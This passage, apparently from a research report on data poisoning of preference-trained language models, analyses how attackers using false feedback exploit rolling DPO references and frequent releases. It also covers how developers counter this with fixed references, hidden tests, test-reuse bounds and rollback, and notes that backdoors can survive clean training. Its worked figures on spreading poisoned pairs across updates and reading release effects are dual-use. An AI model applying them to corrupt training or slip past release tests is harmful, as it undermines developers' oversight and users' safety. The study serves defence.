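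### Fixed references

DPO penalises departures from a reference policy, so an attacker's influence depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the same reference or replaces it after each update. Suppose the unsafe response has a probability of 1%, the penalty strength is 1, and an attacker makes it appear 0.1 better than the safe one in every round. With a fixed reference, the odds of the unsafe response rise by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ in total, and its probability settles at 1.1%. If each version becomes the next reference, the odds rise by that factor in every round, and the probability reaches 60% after 50 rounds.

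The lower bound by Nika and colleagues on the number of poisoned DPO pairs weakens in the same way, because it grows with the square of the target's distance from the reference. In the earlier example with an empty dataset, if the attacker covers the distance of 10 in ten equal steps, with a new reference after each, the minimum falls from about 360 pairs to about 36 in total.

Mixing a fixed set of reference data into each round has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the loop has a single stable outcome wherever it starts. In the two-response example with 10% hostile users, if half the training data came from a reference set with 1% unsafe responses, the unsafe share would stay at about 1%. But if the reference set were 50% unsafe, even entirely honest feedback would reduce the share only to about 47.5%. Wei and Zhang found the same limitation in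 their experiments, where real images pulled the attacked model towards the original mix of classes but not towards what users wanted. A fixed reference limits how far any feedback, true or false, can move the model, so it is most useful for behaviour the developer already trusts.

### What a release reveals

An attacker who can only query a chatbot has to estimate each update's effect from samples. If the target behaviour rises from 10% to 20% of answers, about 100 answers from each version are enough to distinguish the change from chance. A rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 4,000 from each. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities needs far fewer. Even then, the attacker will find it hard to tell what caused a change, because the developer may have altered other things and honest users' feedback has also had an effect. Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker sees everything,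 which is sensible for a guarantee but may exaggerate the danger in practice.

Slower releases give the attacker fewer chances to learn. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 versions a year, while a weekly cycle produces 52. A delay between collecting feedback and training on it also gives the developer time to investigate suspicious accounts. But the delay doesn't reduce the number of false labels, so it does little against an attacker who doesn't need to adjust their plan. It also means honest feedback is about an older version of the model, which is why Cursor's engineers said they kept the cycle short.

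### Tests before release and rollback

A test on prompts that the attacker has not seen can stop a bad version before users receive it, but its success depends on the baseline. In the example that took three months, a test that allowed a rise of half a percentage point over the previous version would pass every update. Comparing each version with the original would reveal a half-point rise after about 40 updates, or eight days, if the test included enough prompts to measure it. Like the attacker, the developer needs about 4,000 answers to tell 1% from 1.5%.

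A hidden test also wears out as the developer reuses it, because each decision to release or reject a version lets some information about the test influence later ones. Labiad and colleagues' analysis of overfitting gives a rough limit. If each use of the test returns only a pass or a fail, b uses have at most $2^b$ possible sequences of results. The chance that a score on n questions is wrong by more than e is then at most

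$$2 \cdot 2^{b}\, e^{-2ne^2},$$

where the e carrying the exponent is the usual constant, 2.718. With 10,000 questions and an allowed error of five percentage points, 66 decisions keep this chance below 5%. At Cursor's pace that is about two weeks. The limit is conservative, but a developer who releases several times a day should replace some of the questions regularly.

Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training can hide a backdoor without erasing it, so a model version that passes a test may still be an unsafe starting point for further training.

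Rollback limits how long users are exposed to a bad version after someone notices it. It works best against sudden changes, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI started to withdraw within days. After a gradual attack, the developer has to work out when the false feedback began, and the most recent version that passed every test may already be partly corrupted. Going back to an earlier version also discards what the model has learned from honest users since then.

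Restoring old weights leaves the false pairs in the developer's records. Training the next update on those records can bring back the target behaviour, so the developer also has to remove or reweight the suspect feedback. The attacker keeps everything learned from the withdrawn versions and also learns from the rollback which change was large enough for the developer to notice.
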